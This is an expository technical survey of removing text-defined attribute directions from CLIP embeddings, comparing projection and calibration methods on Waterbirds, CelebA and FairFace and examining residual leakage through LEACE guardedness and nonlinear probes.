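# What Remains and What Is Lost When Text-Defined Directions Are Removed from Image-Text Embeddings

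## How an attribute named in words is removed from an image-text embedding

An image-text model is a pair of neural networks that turn pictures and texts into vectors in one space, where a picture and a text that describes it lie close together. This space is called a joint embedding, and the vector for each picture or text is its embedding. Search tools use these vectors to find pictures from a written query, and classifiers use them to sort pictures into categories that have no training examples.

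The embeddings also contain information that users don't want, such as the water behind a bird in a photograph or the gender of a face, and a system built on them can come to depend on it. Because text is embedded in the same space, users can describe the unwanted attribute in words, compute the vector for those words, and remove that direction from the embeddings. This requires no labelled pictures or retraining. However, the attribute may still be recoverable from what remains, and the removal may delete other information too.

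### CLIP and zero-shot classification

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder handles images and the other handles text. Each scales its output to length one, so the dot product of an image vector x and a text vector t equals their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. During training, the model compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, and its encoders are adjusted to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others. Nothing in this procedure separates a picture's subject from its surroundings. Anything that helps match pictures with captions can end up in the vector, and captions mention beaches and women as readily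 as birds and doctors.

Zero-shot classification reuses this matching of images to text. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and embeds each one. The model assigns the image to the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure is equivalent to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Editing the class prompts therefore changes the classifier.

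### Spurious attributes and the groups they mislead

A spurious attribute is a property that correlates with the class in some data but does not define it. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake on one side, bamboo or broadleaf forest on the other. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The test set spreads each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images to measure. (Waterbirds also has some labelling errors; *Mitigating Spurious Correlation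 via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version.)

CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, has the same structure. The class is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Groups that small have little effect on average accuracy, so researchers compute accuracy for each group and report the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier in the ordinary way, it scored 97.3% on average on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

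Zero-shot CLIP has the same problem, though it wasn't trained on either dataset. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, measured Waterbirds accuracy of 84.4% on average and 45.3% in the worst group, using the larger of two CLIP versions. For the same version, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, report 89.3% and 36.4%. The worst-group figures differ by about nine points even before any editing, so they are best compared only within a paper.

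*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains 108,501 face images, most of them from Flickr, balanced across seven race groups and labelled for race, gender and age. Three crowd workers judged each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if at least two agreed. They then trained a model on those labels and rechecked by hand the faces where the model's prediction differed from the label. The labels record how a person looks to annotators, which is not always how that person identifies. FairFace has no separate attribute to predict, such as bird type or hair colour. Researchers use it to see what an embedding reveals about a face or, as Chuang and colleagues do, to check whether a search for "a photo of a smart person" returns a lopsided set of people.

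### From a phrase to a projection

The class prompts themselves lean towards the backgrounds. Chuang and colleagues found that the landbird prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a land prompt and 0.66 with a water prompt. For the waterbird prompt the figures are 0.65 and 0.70. Their remedy borrows from earlier work on word embeddings. They write prompts that name the attribute and embed them, which gives text-defined directions, and they make these vectors the columns of a matrix A. For Waterbirds there are eight such prompts, among them "This is a land background" and "This is a picture of an ocean". The matrix that removes them is

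P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The formula is easiest to follow from the right, applied to an embedding x. The product Aᵀx lists the dot products of x with each prompt. Prompts overlap (an ocean and a beach have a lot in common), so this list counts their shared content more than once, and the factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for that. Multiplying by A then builds the combination of prompts that comes closest to x. Subtracting this combination leaves the part of x that is perpendicular to every prompt. The operation is an orthogonal projection: it deletes the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace and keeps the perpendicular rest. With a single column a it reduces to Px = x − (a·x / a·a) a.

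There are two common ways to build A. One uses whole attribute prompts, as Chuang and colleagues do. PRISM-mini, the simpler of two methods from Molahasani and colleagues, also does this, but takes the attributes from a language model. The other uses differences between prompts. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, subtract the embedding of "land background" from that of "water background". Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, subtract "a photo of a male doctor" from "a photo of a female doctor", after averaging over several phrasings of each.

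Projecting the whole prompts out of an embedding leaves it with zero similarity to each prompt, while projecting out only the differences between prompts leaves it equally similar to all of them, and that similarity can still be large. Every difference is a combination of whole prompts, so projecting out the whole prompts removes everything that projecting out the differences would, plus one further direction that carries content the prompts share. Whether removing that extra direction causes the harm is a separate question.

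In a small example from Adila and colleagues, the first coordinate of an embedding represents the background (positive for water, negative for land) and the second represents the bird (positive for landbird, negative for waterbird). A landbird photographed over water has the embedding x = (0.7, 0.3). The embeddings of the class prompts also encode each bird's usual background, so waterbird is (0.4, −0.6) and landbird is (−0.4, 0.6). The waterbird score is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 and the landbird score is −0.10, so the classifier wrongly labels the image a waterbird.

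Now suppose the text-defined direction for the background is slightly off, a = (0.9, 0.1). Then a·x = 0.66 and a·a = 0.82, and their ratio is about 0.805. Subtracting 0.805a from x leaves Px = (−0.024, 0.220). The waterbird score becomes −0.141 and the landbird score 0.141, so the classifier is right. (The example ignores the rescaling to length one.) But the bird coordinate also falls from 0.30 to 0.22, because a has a small bird component. Removing the exact background direction, (1, 0), would have left that coordinate at 0.30.

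### Projecting the prompts, the images or both

In the example, the projection acts on the image. Chuang and colleagues project only the text, and PRISM-mini projects both. Two properties of P make this choice matter much less for zero-shot classification than one might expect.

Write Q for A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, so that P = I − Q. Transposing Q gives Q back, which makes P symmetric. Multiplying Q by itself also gives Q back, since the AᵀA in the middle cancels against one of the inverses. Hence PP = I − 2Q + Q = P, and projecting a second time changes nothing. Mathematicians call such a matrix idempotent. It follows that

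(Pt)·x = tᵀPx = t·(Px)

(Pt)·(Px) = tᵀPPx = tᵀPx

All three methods give the same dot product. In the bird example, projecting the waterbird prompt instead of the image changes the prompt from (0.4, −0.6) to (0.071, −0.637), and the dot product of the projected prompt with the unprojected image is again −0.141.

Projection shortens vectors, which complicates the use of cosine similarity. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) describes this for a different projection, onto axes spanned by class names, where the projected embeddings fall inside the unit sphere and rescaling them to length one changes their similarities. In zero-shot classification, rescaling the image embedding divides every class score by the same number, so the highest-scoring class stays the same, but rescaling the prompt embeddings divides each score by a different number and can change which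 class scores highest. Projecting only the class prompts therefore gives the same decisions as projecting both images and prompts, provided both procedures normalise the prompts in the same way.

The guarantee does not hold in image search, where one query ranks many images, because rescaling the projected images divides each score by a different number and can change the order. It also fails for edits that are not orthogonal projections, such as the calibrated matrix that Chuang and colleagues offer as an improvement on P. That matrix shrinks some further directions without deleting them.

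Projecting only one side orthogonally cannot lower zero-shot accuracy by misaligning the image and text embeddings, because projecting the other side as well would not change any decision. Misalignment is a common objection to one-sided editing. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, found social biases of different kinds and strengths in the two sets of embeddings, and they argue that removing bias from one side misaligns them and so lowers accuracy. That may well hold for edits that a network learns. For orthogonal projection, projecting the images cannot explain a difference in accuracy between PRISM-mini and the text-only projection, so any difference must come from the choice of prompts or some detail of the evaluation, such as normalisation.

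The text-only version does not change the image embeddings, a gap that Lian and colleagues also point out. If a company stores ten million image embeddings and projects only its class prompts, its classifier ignores the deleted directions, but the stored embeddings stay the same. Anyone who trains another classifier on them can identify the backgrounds as well as before. Asking what remains of an attribute after removal only makes sense once P has been applied to the image embeddings.

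### Probes, leakage and damage

Researchers usually test what embeddings encode with a probe, which is a classifier trained on those embeddings. For example, they train a probe to predict gender from the embeddings of some FairFace images, then measure its accuracy on the rest. If it does no better than guessing, the embeddings contain no gender information that this probe can use.

A linear probe, typically logistic regression, can draw only flat boundaries, while a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can draw curved ones. A nonlinear probe can therefore detect an attribute that a linear probe misses. Suppose that along some axis the photographs with water sit at either −1 or +1 and the photographs with land sit at 0. No single cut-off separates the two groups, but a rule based on distance from zero separates them perfectly.

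Residual leakage is information about the removed attribute that a probe can still recover from the edited embeddings. Lian and colleagues instead use "attribute leakage" to mean the length of an embedding's component in the attribute subspace. A full projection always sets this length to zero, even if a probe can still recover information about the attribute.

An attribute can remain easy to predict after a direction for it is removed. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed gender directions from CLIP embeddings of FairFace images, using directions learned from labels, not text. They trained a linear classifier for gender, deleted the direction it used, and repeated the process on the remainder. A newly trained linear probe predicted gender with 94.7% accuracy before any removal, 92.9% after one direction was removed, and 59.3% after ten, where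 guessing gives 50%. These directions were fitted to the images themselves, an advantage that directions from text prompts lack.

Collateral damage is the loss or distortion of information other than the removed attribute. *SANER* (2024) notes that removing gender also strips it from "a photo of a female doctor", where the user asked for it. This is a real drawback but not collateral damage, because gender is the attribute the projection was meant to remove. Zhao and colleagues' removal of age did cause collateral damage. Deleting ten age directions cut a probe's accuracy on gender from 94.7% to 55.5% and on race from 71.4% to 30.8%. The first five directions lowered accuracy on age from 60.2% to 30.0% and left gender at 94.0% and race at 69.6%. The next five caused most of the loss in gender and race but lowered age only to 29.6%, still well above the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine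 age groups.

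## The case that a named attribute can be projected out

The case for projection starts from how CLIP learns. Take two training pairs: a photograph x₁ of a gull over a lake with its caption t₁, and a photograph x₂ of a gull over a field with its caption t₂. Because training favours the true pairs over the mismatched ones, it increases the quantity

x₁·t₁ + x₂·t₂ − x₁·t₂ − x₂·t₁ = (x₁ − x₂)·(t₁ − t₂)

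The photographs differ mainly in their backgrounds, and so do the captions. Training therefore encourages a lake in a photograph to shift the image embedding in the same direction that the word "lake" shifts the text embedding. If this works well, a prompt about water also gives the direction that represents water in image embeddings, and projecting it out removes the information about water. When projection fails, defenders of this view say that the direction exists but was estimated slightly wrong from the prompts, as in the bird example from Adila and colleagues, where (0.9, 0.1) was used instead of (1, 0).

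In *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) relied on this link between words and images to train without pictures. They had a language model write 10,000 captions that mixed birds and backgrounds evenly, tuned CLIP's class prompts on the captions, and then used the prompts on photographs. Simple text training transferred poorly because the prompts learned to match class names that appeared verbatim in the captions. Training the prompts to predict the background together with the bird reduced the problem.

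Molahasani and colleagues checked whether text contains the same bias as images by running zero-shot classification on written scene descriptions. The worst group scored 33.1% on descriptions and 38.3% on photographs, which they take as support. But these are different groups, and the one that scored 33.1% on descriptions scored 87.6% on photographs. Text therefore has a background bias, but it doesn't affect the same birds to the same degree.

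### What plain projection achieved

On CelebA, as on Waterbirds, the class prompts differ in how similar they are to the attribute prompts. Chuang and colleagues found that the dark-hair prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with male prompts and 0.78 with female ones, while the blond-hair prompt has similarities of 0.77 and 0.85, respectively. Switching from dark to blond therefore raises the similarity to "female" by 0.07 and lowers the similarity to "male" by 0.06, a total shift of 0.13. The total for Waterbirds, using the similarities given earlier, is 0.14, so one might expect projection to help about equally on both datasets.

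It did not. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets, for two versions of CLIP, ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-L/14.

| Chuang and colleagues | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6 (77.3) | 45.3 (84.4) | 75.9 (82.3) | 72.8 (87.6) |
| Plain projection | 48.1 (83.6) | 61.4 (86.4) | 61.4 (86.4) | 71.1 (87.0) |
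| Calibrated projection | 74.0 (78.7) | 68.8 (84.5) | 82.2 (84.4) | 76.1 (86.2) |

Two neighbouring cells in the middle row are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The CelebA cell is probably right, because Chuang and colleagues report the same figures in a separate experiment on ResNet-50. No separate experiment supports the Waterbirds cell. Wu and Cai (2025) repeat its figures in *SegDebias*, but they most likely copied them, since their other figures for these methods also match the original table. Molahasani and colleagues give 45.3 (86.4) for the same cell, and 45.3 is also the zero-shot figure in the row above. The large gain for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is therefore too uncertain to rely on.

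The other three cells show a gain of 8.5 points on Waterbirds and losses of 14.5 and 1.7 points on CelebA. Where the loss was largest, average accuracy rose by 4.1 points, so plain projection had moved the errors onto one group rather than simply erasing hair colour.

Image search gave similarly mixed results. For ten searches on FairFace, Chuang and colleagues measured how far the gender split in the top 1,000 results was from equal. Their score is the logarithm of the larger share divided by one half, averaged over the searches. Both CLIP versions they tested scored 0.206 before projection, or about 61% one gender. Plain projection lowered the score to 0.146 (about 58%) for the smaller version, ViT-B/32, but raised it to 0.349 (about 71%) for ViT-L/14.

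### Calibrating the projection

Chuang and colleagues attribute these failures to the estimate. A few prompts may not describe a background fully, and their description includes some error. One result from images fits this explanation. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports that, with a ResNet version of CLIP, projecting out the embedding of each picture's own background raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.1% to 75.2%, while projecting out that of a random scene photograph raised it only to 48.3%.

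To improve the estimate without images, Chuang and colleagues write pairs of prompts that name the same class with different attributes, such as "This is a picture of a landbird with land background" and the same sentence with "water background". With the background gone, the two embeddings should be the same. They therefore look for the matrix P that minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

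Here P₀ is the plain projection, zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of a pair, |S| is the number of pairs, and λ sets how much the pairs count. The formula rewards a matrix that stays close to P₀ and penalises any difference that remains within a pair. Setting its derivative to zero gives the solution directly, with no training:

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

With a single pair and d = zᵢ − zⱼ, the inverse divides the part of a vector along d by 1 + λ‖d‖² and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.95, ‖d‖² is 0.10, and with λ = 1,000, the value Chuang and colleagues use, the part along d shrinks to 1/101 of its length. With many pairs, the directions that recur across pairs shrink most.

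Calibration raised worst-group accuracy above both zero-shot and plain projection in all four columns of the table. With ViT-L/14, calibrated projection uses no training images and scores 68.8% in the worst group on Waterbirds and 76.1% on CelebA. An ordinary linear classifier trained on labelled image embeddings scores 65.9% and 28.3%, because it learns the correlation in the training images. A small network trained to bring embeddings of the same class together does better than either, with 86.9% and 84.6%. The choice of λ matters little. With ResNet-50, lowering it from 1,000 to 200 lowers the score by about two points on each dataset. In the FairFace searches, calibration brought the gender score for ViT-L/14 back to 0.200, about where it started, and lowered the race score from 0.768 to 0.461.

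Some of the results are harder to explain by imprecise prompts alone. Chuang and colleagues tested each half of the method separately on ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, calibration without P₀ reached 55.6%, compared with 74.0% for the two together. On CelebA it reached 81.6% against 82.2%, so P₀ added almost nothing. They explain the CelebA result by saying that gender is easy to describe in a prompt. If so, projecting out the gender prompts should have worked, but plain projection lost 14.5 points on CelebA.

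The prompt pairs must also name the classes. When Chuang and colleagues used pairs that mention only the attribute, worst-group accuracy on ResNet-50 fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA, far below the zero-shot figure of 75.9%. If gender had one direction that was the same for everyone, the difference between "male" and "female" would work as well as the difference between "male celebrity with dark hair" and "female celebrity with dark hair". One possible reply is that the longer prompts give a better estimate because they are closer to what the pictures show. Either way, the user has to know the classes in advance, and the resulting matrix is fitted to one task, which is narrower than removing gender from the embedding.

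The size of the gain also depends on the zero-shot baseline. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports zero-shot worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 of only 26.5% on Waterbirds and 27.0% on CelebA, alongside the same calibrated figures of 68.8% and 76.1%. Calibration gains 49 points on CelebA from this baseline, compared with 3 in Chuang and colleagues' own table. In the 2025 comparison, adding a description of the group to each class prompt, without projection, raised CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9%. Much of the apparent effect of projection could therefore come from the wording of the class prompts.

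### Letting a language model name the attributes

Chuang and colleagues write their attribute prompts by hand, so the user has to know what misleads the model. PRISM, the method of Molahasani and colleagues, uses a language model instead. Given the class names, the language model lists attributes that might mislead CLIP, such as deserts for camels and bamboo for pandas, then writes scene descriptions that combine every class with every attribute.

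PRISM-mini simply projects out the listed attributes. The full method learns its matrix by gradient descent on the scene descriptions. For two descriptions of the same class with different attributes, the loss is one minus their similarity, so training brings them together. For two descriptions of different classes with the same attribute, the loss is the amount by which their similarity exceeds a margin, and training pushes them apart until it no longer does. A margin of 0.6 worked best on both datasets. Molahasani and colleagues apply the learned matrix to images and prompts alike, with these results:

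| Molahasani and colleagues | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 38.3 (92.8) | 36.4 (89.3) | 75.8 (82.4) | 72.8 (87.6) |
| PRISM-mini | 62.0 (91.7) | 69.5 (92.6) | 70.3 (79.2) | 82.6 (84.4) |
| PRISM | 70.2 (91.9) | 84.2 (93.6) | 83.3 (89.0) | 84.0 (86.9) |

PRISM-mini provides the best evidence that the choice of prompts matters. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, it scores 82.6%, compared with 71.1% for Chuang and colleagues' hand-written prompts. Apart from details of the evaluation, only the prompts can account for the difference. With ResNet-50 on the same dataset, however, PRISM-mini lowers worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 70.3%. Two independent lists of prompts have failed in this setting, which suggests that a few badly chosen words do not fully explain the problem.

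The full method's higher scores are weaker evidence of removal. Its loss pushes the classes apart as well as bringing the attributes together, so some of the improvement may come from distinguishing the birds better rather than from reducing background information. The loss also doesn't require the learned matrix to be an orthogonal projection or to delete any direction completely.

PRISM's results also depend heavily on the choice of language model. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with GPT-4o, 77.9% with o1, 68.3% with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. The last two scored lower than unedited CLIP, which reached 72.8%. A user without labelled images could not tell which of these results to expect. They also could not tell which margin or number of descriptions would work best, because measuring worst-group accuracy requires images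 with group labels.

### What theory guarantees

The strongest theoretical support for the view comes from work on language models. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, defines an embedding as linearly guarded when no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. The main theorem is that an embedding is linearly guarded exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute, or equivalently, when every group defined by the attribute has the same mean embedding.

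If all groups have the same mean embedding, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean embedding, so its average output is the same for every group. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor would do at least as well by always giving that average. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant guess gives a lower cross-entropy than any constant.

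When an attribute has two values, such as land and water, the mean embeddings of the two groups differ by a vector δ. If a share p of the images shows water, the covariance between the embedding and the attribute is p(1 − p)δ, which lies along a single direction. A linear edit therefore achieves guardedness exactly when it sends δ to zero, as an orthogonal projection that removes δ does. For an attribute with k values, at most k − 1 directions need to be removed, so FairFace's nine age groups require removing at most eight of the hundreds of dimensions in a CLIP embedding.

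If an attribute survives many deletions, that does not prove it needs many directions. Zhao and colleagues deleted ten directions from CLIP without fully hiding gender, but these were the directions their trained classifiers used. Such a direction generally differs from δ, because a classifier also depends on how the coordinates vary together. Part of the mean difference therefore survives each deletion, and the next probe can use it. *LEACE* reports the same pattern for parts of speech in the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of the classifier-based procedure deleted 360 dimensions and still left the part of speech detectable, while the new method hid it from linear classifiers by deleting 17.

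The *LEACE* edit itself is an oblique projection: it deletes δ while keeping a complement that need not be perpendicular to it. For a two-valued attribute the two edits are

orthogonal: x − (δᵀx / δᵀδ) δ

oblique: x − (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

where μ is the mean embedding and Σ its covariance matrix. Both move an embedding only along δ. The oblique version uses correlations between coordinates to decide how far, and it makes the smallest average squared change of any linear edit that achieves guardedness. In an example from *LEACE*, the first coordinate and the attribute are independent and each equals +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. The orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, with an average squared change of 2. The oblique one replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, with a change of 1. Neither result contains more information than the other,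 so a classifier trained again on the edited embeddings gains nothing from the oblique version. The benefit goes to a classifier that stays as it was, because the coordinates remain closer to the values it expects.

In a test on short biographies, deleting one direction from BERT's embeddings reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose again to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited embeddings. Guardedness equalises the average embeddings of women and men overall but not among nurses or among surgeons, and a retrained classifier can exploit the differences that remain within each profession.

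### What a text prompt does not supply

Computing δ requires image embeddings with labels for the attribute, and the images must come from the right distribution. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, with 95% of each over its usual background. Then waterbirds appear in 95% of the pictures with water and 5% of the pictures with land. If bird and background contribute separately to the embedding, δ is the background difference plus 0.9 times the bird difference, so removing δ also removes part of the bird difference. If every bird appears equally often over both backgrounds, the bird part cancels and δ is the background difference alone.

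No choice of direction avoids this problem while bird and background remain correlated. The two go together in 95% of the pictures, so a linear classifier that identifies the bird also helps to predict the background. If an embedding lets a linear classifier tell the birds apart, it can't be linearly guarded against the background on this data. The sensible aim is guardedness on balanced data, which someone has to collect and label. Even then, the guarantee covers only linear predictors, and nonlinear ones may still recover the attribute.

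A text prompt supplies only a direction a, without the labels or the distribution, and the theorem applies to that direction only if a is parallel to δ. When the angle between them is θ, orthogonal projection leaves a mean difference of length ‖δ‖ sin θ. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between a and δ therefore leaves 14% of the difference, and a similarity of 0.9 leaves 44%. How well a probe can use the remainder depends on how widely the embeddings spread along it. With several prompts, θ is the angle between δ and the subspace that the prompts span. Adding a prompt can reduce what remains of δ and never increases it, but it also deletes one more direction.

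The argument from contrastive training gives a reason to expect (x₁ − x₂)·(t₁ − t₂) to be positive, which means only that the angle θ is below 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, projection would leave 87% of the mean difference in place. The benchmark results do not show how large θ is either. Chuang and colleagues and Molahasani and colleagues judge their Waterbirds and CelebA edits by how accurately CLIP then names the bird or the hair colour, and a classifier can stop relying on the background while the image embeddings still reveal it.

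## The case that the attribute survives removal

Researchers had seen a deleted attribute return in word embeddings before anyone applied projection to CLIP. Word embeddings give each word one vector and place words used in similar contexts close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) introduced an early debiasing method that works much like text-defined projection. It takes ten gendered pairs such as "he" and "she", subtracts one vector in each pair from the other, and finds the main direction that the differences share. It then removes this direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition, so "nurse" loses its gender component but "mother" keeps it.

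In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remains in word vectors after debiasing. They labelled each word as male-biased if its original vector pointed more towards "he" and female-biased if it pointed more towards "she". From 26,189 words they took the 500 with the strongest male bias, such as "burly" and "hero", and the 500 with the strongest female bias, such as "petite" and "sassy". They then split the debiased vectors into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance and uses no labels. The clusters matched the original labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier with curved boundaries on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words. It predicted the labels of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before debiasing.

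Another method, GN-GloVe, trains word vectors to concentrate gender information in one coordinate, which users can drop. After removing that coordinate, Gonen and Goldberg still got 85.6% accuracy from the clustering and 96.5% from the classifier.

A word's gender also shows in its neighbours. Deleting one direction barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg calculated the share of male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this share and the word's original bias was 0.74 before debiasing and 0.69 after.

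These tests used the most biased words, and a typical word would be harder to classify. K-means with two clusters assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. A linear rule therefore recovered 92.5% of the labels, and the tests don't show that gender is encoded nonlinearly. The labels were most likely recoverable because the direction taken from ten pairs was not parallel to the mean difference δ, so the average male-biased word still differed from the average female-biased word. A defender of projection could accept these results and argue for using a better direction.

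### When the averages agree and the groups still differ

Removing even a perfect direction can leave the attribute in place. Suppose an edit has removed δ exactly, so the condition for linear guardedness from *LEACE* holds. A remaining coordinate, u, could still be 0 for everyone in group A, 2 for half of group B and −2 for the other half, so that both groups average zero.

If the groups are the same size, the best constant guess gives each a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Because the averages are equal, a logistic probe can't improve on this.

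A threshold set by hand, which assigns everyone with u above 1 to group B, classifies all of A and half of B correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. As a logistic model with the score u − 1, this rule has a loss of 0.31 on the cases it gets right and 3.05 on those it gets wrong. Its average loss is 1.00, which is worse than that of the constant guess. A probe that uses u² is 100% accurate, because u² is 0 for everyone in A and 4 for everyone in B.

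A guarantee about convex loss therefore does not extend to accuracy, even for linear rules. The accuracy of a fitted logistic probe can also mislead here, because on a finite sample its weights are tiny but not exactly zero. Chance imbalances in the sample then determine whether its accuracy is about 25%, 50% or 75%, while its loss stays near 0.69.

Photographs in Waterbirds could produce such a pattern. If oceans lay on one side of the forests along some axis and lakes on the other, the average water picture could match the average land picture on that axis. Removing δ would leave that axis in place, and so would removing a single direction from "land" to "water". A longer list of prompts that named oceans and lakes separately might remove it, because the difference between those two prompts could point along the axis. In this one respect, a text-defined subspace can remove something that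 an edit based on group averages misses.

### Whether a linear classifier can use what remains

Zero-shot classification only compares dot products, which cannot compute u². A nonlinear leak is therefore arguably harmless as long as everything built on the embeddings is linear.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) examined this argument in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Their definition of guardedness is slightly looser than the one in *LEACE* because it allows the best predictor from a given family to improve on the best constant guess by less than some small number ε. They asked whether the decisions of a classifier trained on guarded embeddings can still reveal the attribute.

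When an attribute has two values and a classifier has two classes, the classifier's decisions cannot reveal the attribute if the embedding is guarded against thresholded models. These models output one of two values, depending on which side of a flat boundary the embedding falls. A yes-or-no rule applied to the classifier's yes-or-no decision is itself a yes-or-no rule on the embedding. So if the decisions revealed the attribute, the same boundary would have worked as a probe, and the embedding would not have been guarded.

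The equal-means example does not meet this condition, because the rule "u above 1" is a thresholded model and scores 75%. So an embedding can satisfy the *LEACE* condition exactly while a two-class linear classifier gives one of its labels only to members of group B. Likewise, an image search that ranks pictures by u returns only members of group B until it has used up the quarter of the collection at u = 2, even though the two groups have the same average score.

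With more than two classes, the leak can be complete. Add a second coordinate that is always 1, so that the embeddings are (u, 1), and let three class prompts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The dot products are:

| Embedding | Class (1, 0) | Class (0, 1) | Class (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, u = 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Group B, u = 2 | **2** | 1 | −2 |
| Group B, u = −2 | −2 | 1 | **2** |

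The highest score in each row, in bold, decides the class. Everyone in group A gets the middle class and nobody in group B does, so the predicted class reveals the group exactly. Rescaling the embeddings to length one does not change any decision. An ordinary zero-shot classifier therefore separates two groups that no logistic probe can distinguish.

Each score is a linear function of the embedding, but choosing the highest of several scores is not a linear operation. The boundary between any two classes is flat, but several flat boundaries together can enclose a region. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and a four-class model that identifies the quadrant. They also prove more generally that if flat boundaries divide the space into K regions and everyone in a region has the same attribute value, some K-class linear model's predictions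 reveal the attribute almost perfectly.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists, and real class prompts may not behave this way. The three class vectors above were chosen to expose u. Prompts for three bird species would leak the background only if they differed along an axis where the backgrounds differ in spread. This could realistically happen with CLIP, since the similarities measured by Chuang and colleagues show that its class prompts lean towards backgrounds, but the theorem doesn't establish how often. The objection also covers only one use of the embeddings, because anyone who obtains a stored collection can train a neural network on it.

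### What nonlinear probes recover after linear removal

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applied the *LEACE* edit to embeddings from text models and CLIP, then trained a small neural network to predict the attribute from the edited embeddings.

Their text results cover 13 language models and three attributes. After the edit, the network predicted gender in short biographies with 74.3% accuracy on average, while always naming the more common gender gives 53.9%. For Llama-3.2-3B, it reached 88.9%. The network scored 69.3% on sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, against a baseline of 56.0%, and 73.2% on the safety of a response, against 51.0%.

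Avitan and colleagues also tested whether unequal spread, as in the example with u, accounts for the leak. They computed each group's covariance matrix, found the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most, and projected those out as well. Accuracy on sycophancy fell to 56.3%, almost exactly the baseline, so unequal spread explains nearly all of the measured sycophancy leak. Accuracy on gender fell only to 68.7%, so about three quarters of the measured gender leak must lie in a more complicated pattern or in more than two directions.

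The CLIP results come from CelebA photographs, with each of the dataset's 40 facial attributes removed in turn. The table shows how far the network's accuracy exceeded the baseline of always giving the more common answer.

| Attribute removed from CLIP embeddings | Points above baseline after *LEACE* |
|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 40.0 |
| Gender | 37.3 |
| Smiling | 30.3 |
| Heavy makeup | 25.0 |
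| Young | 11.0 |
| Blond hair | 5.0 |
| Average over 40 attributes | 6.4 |

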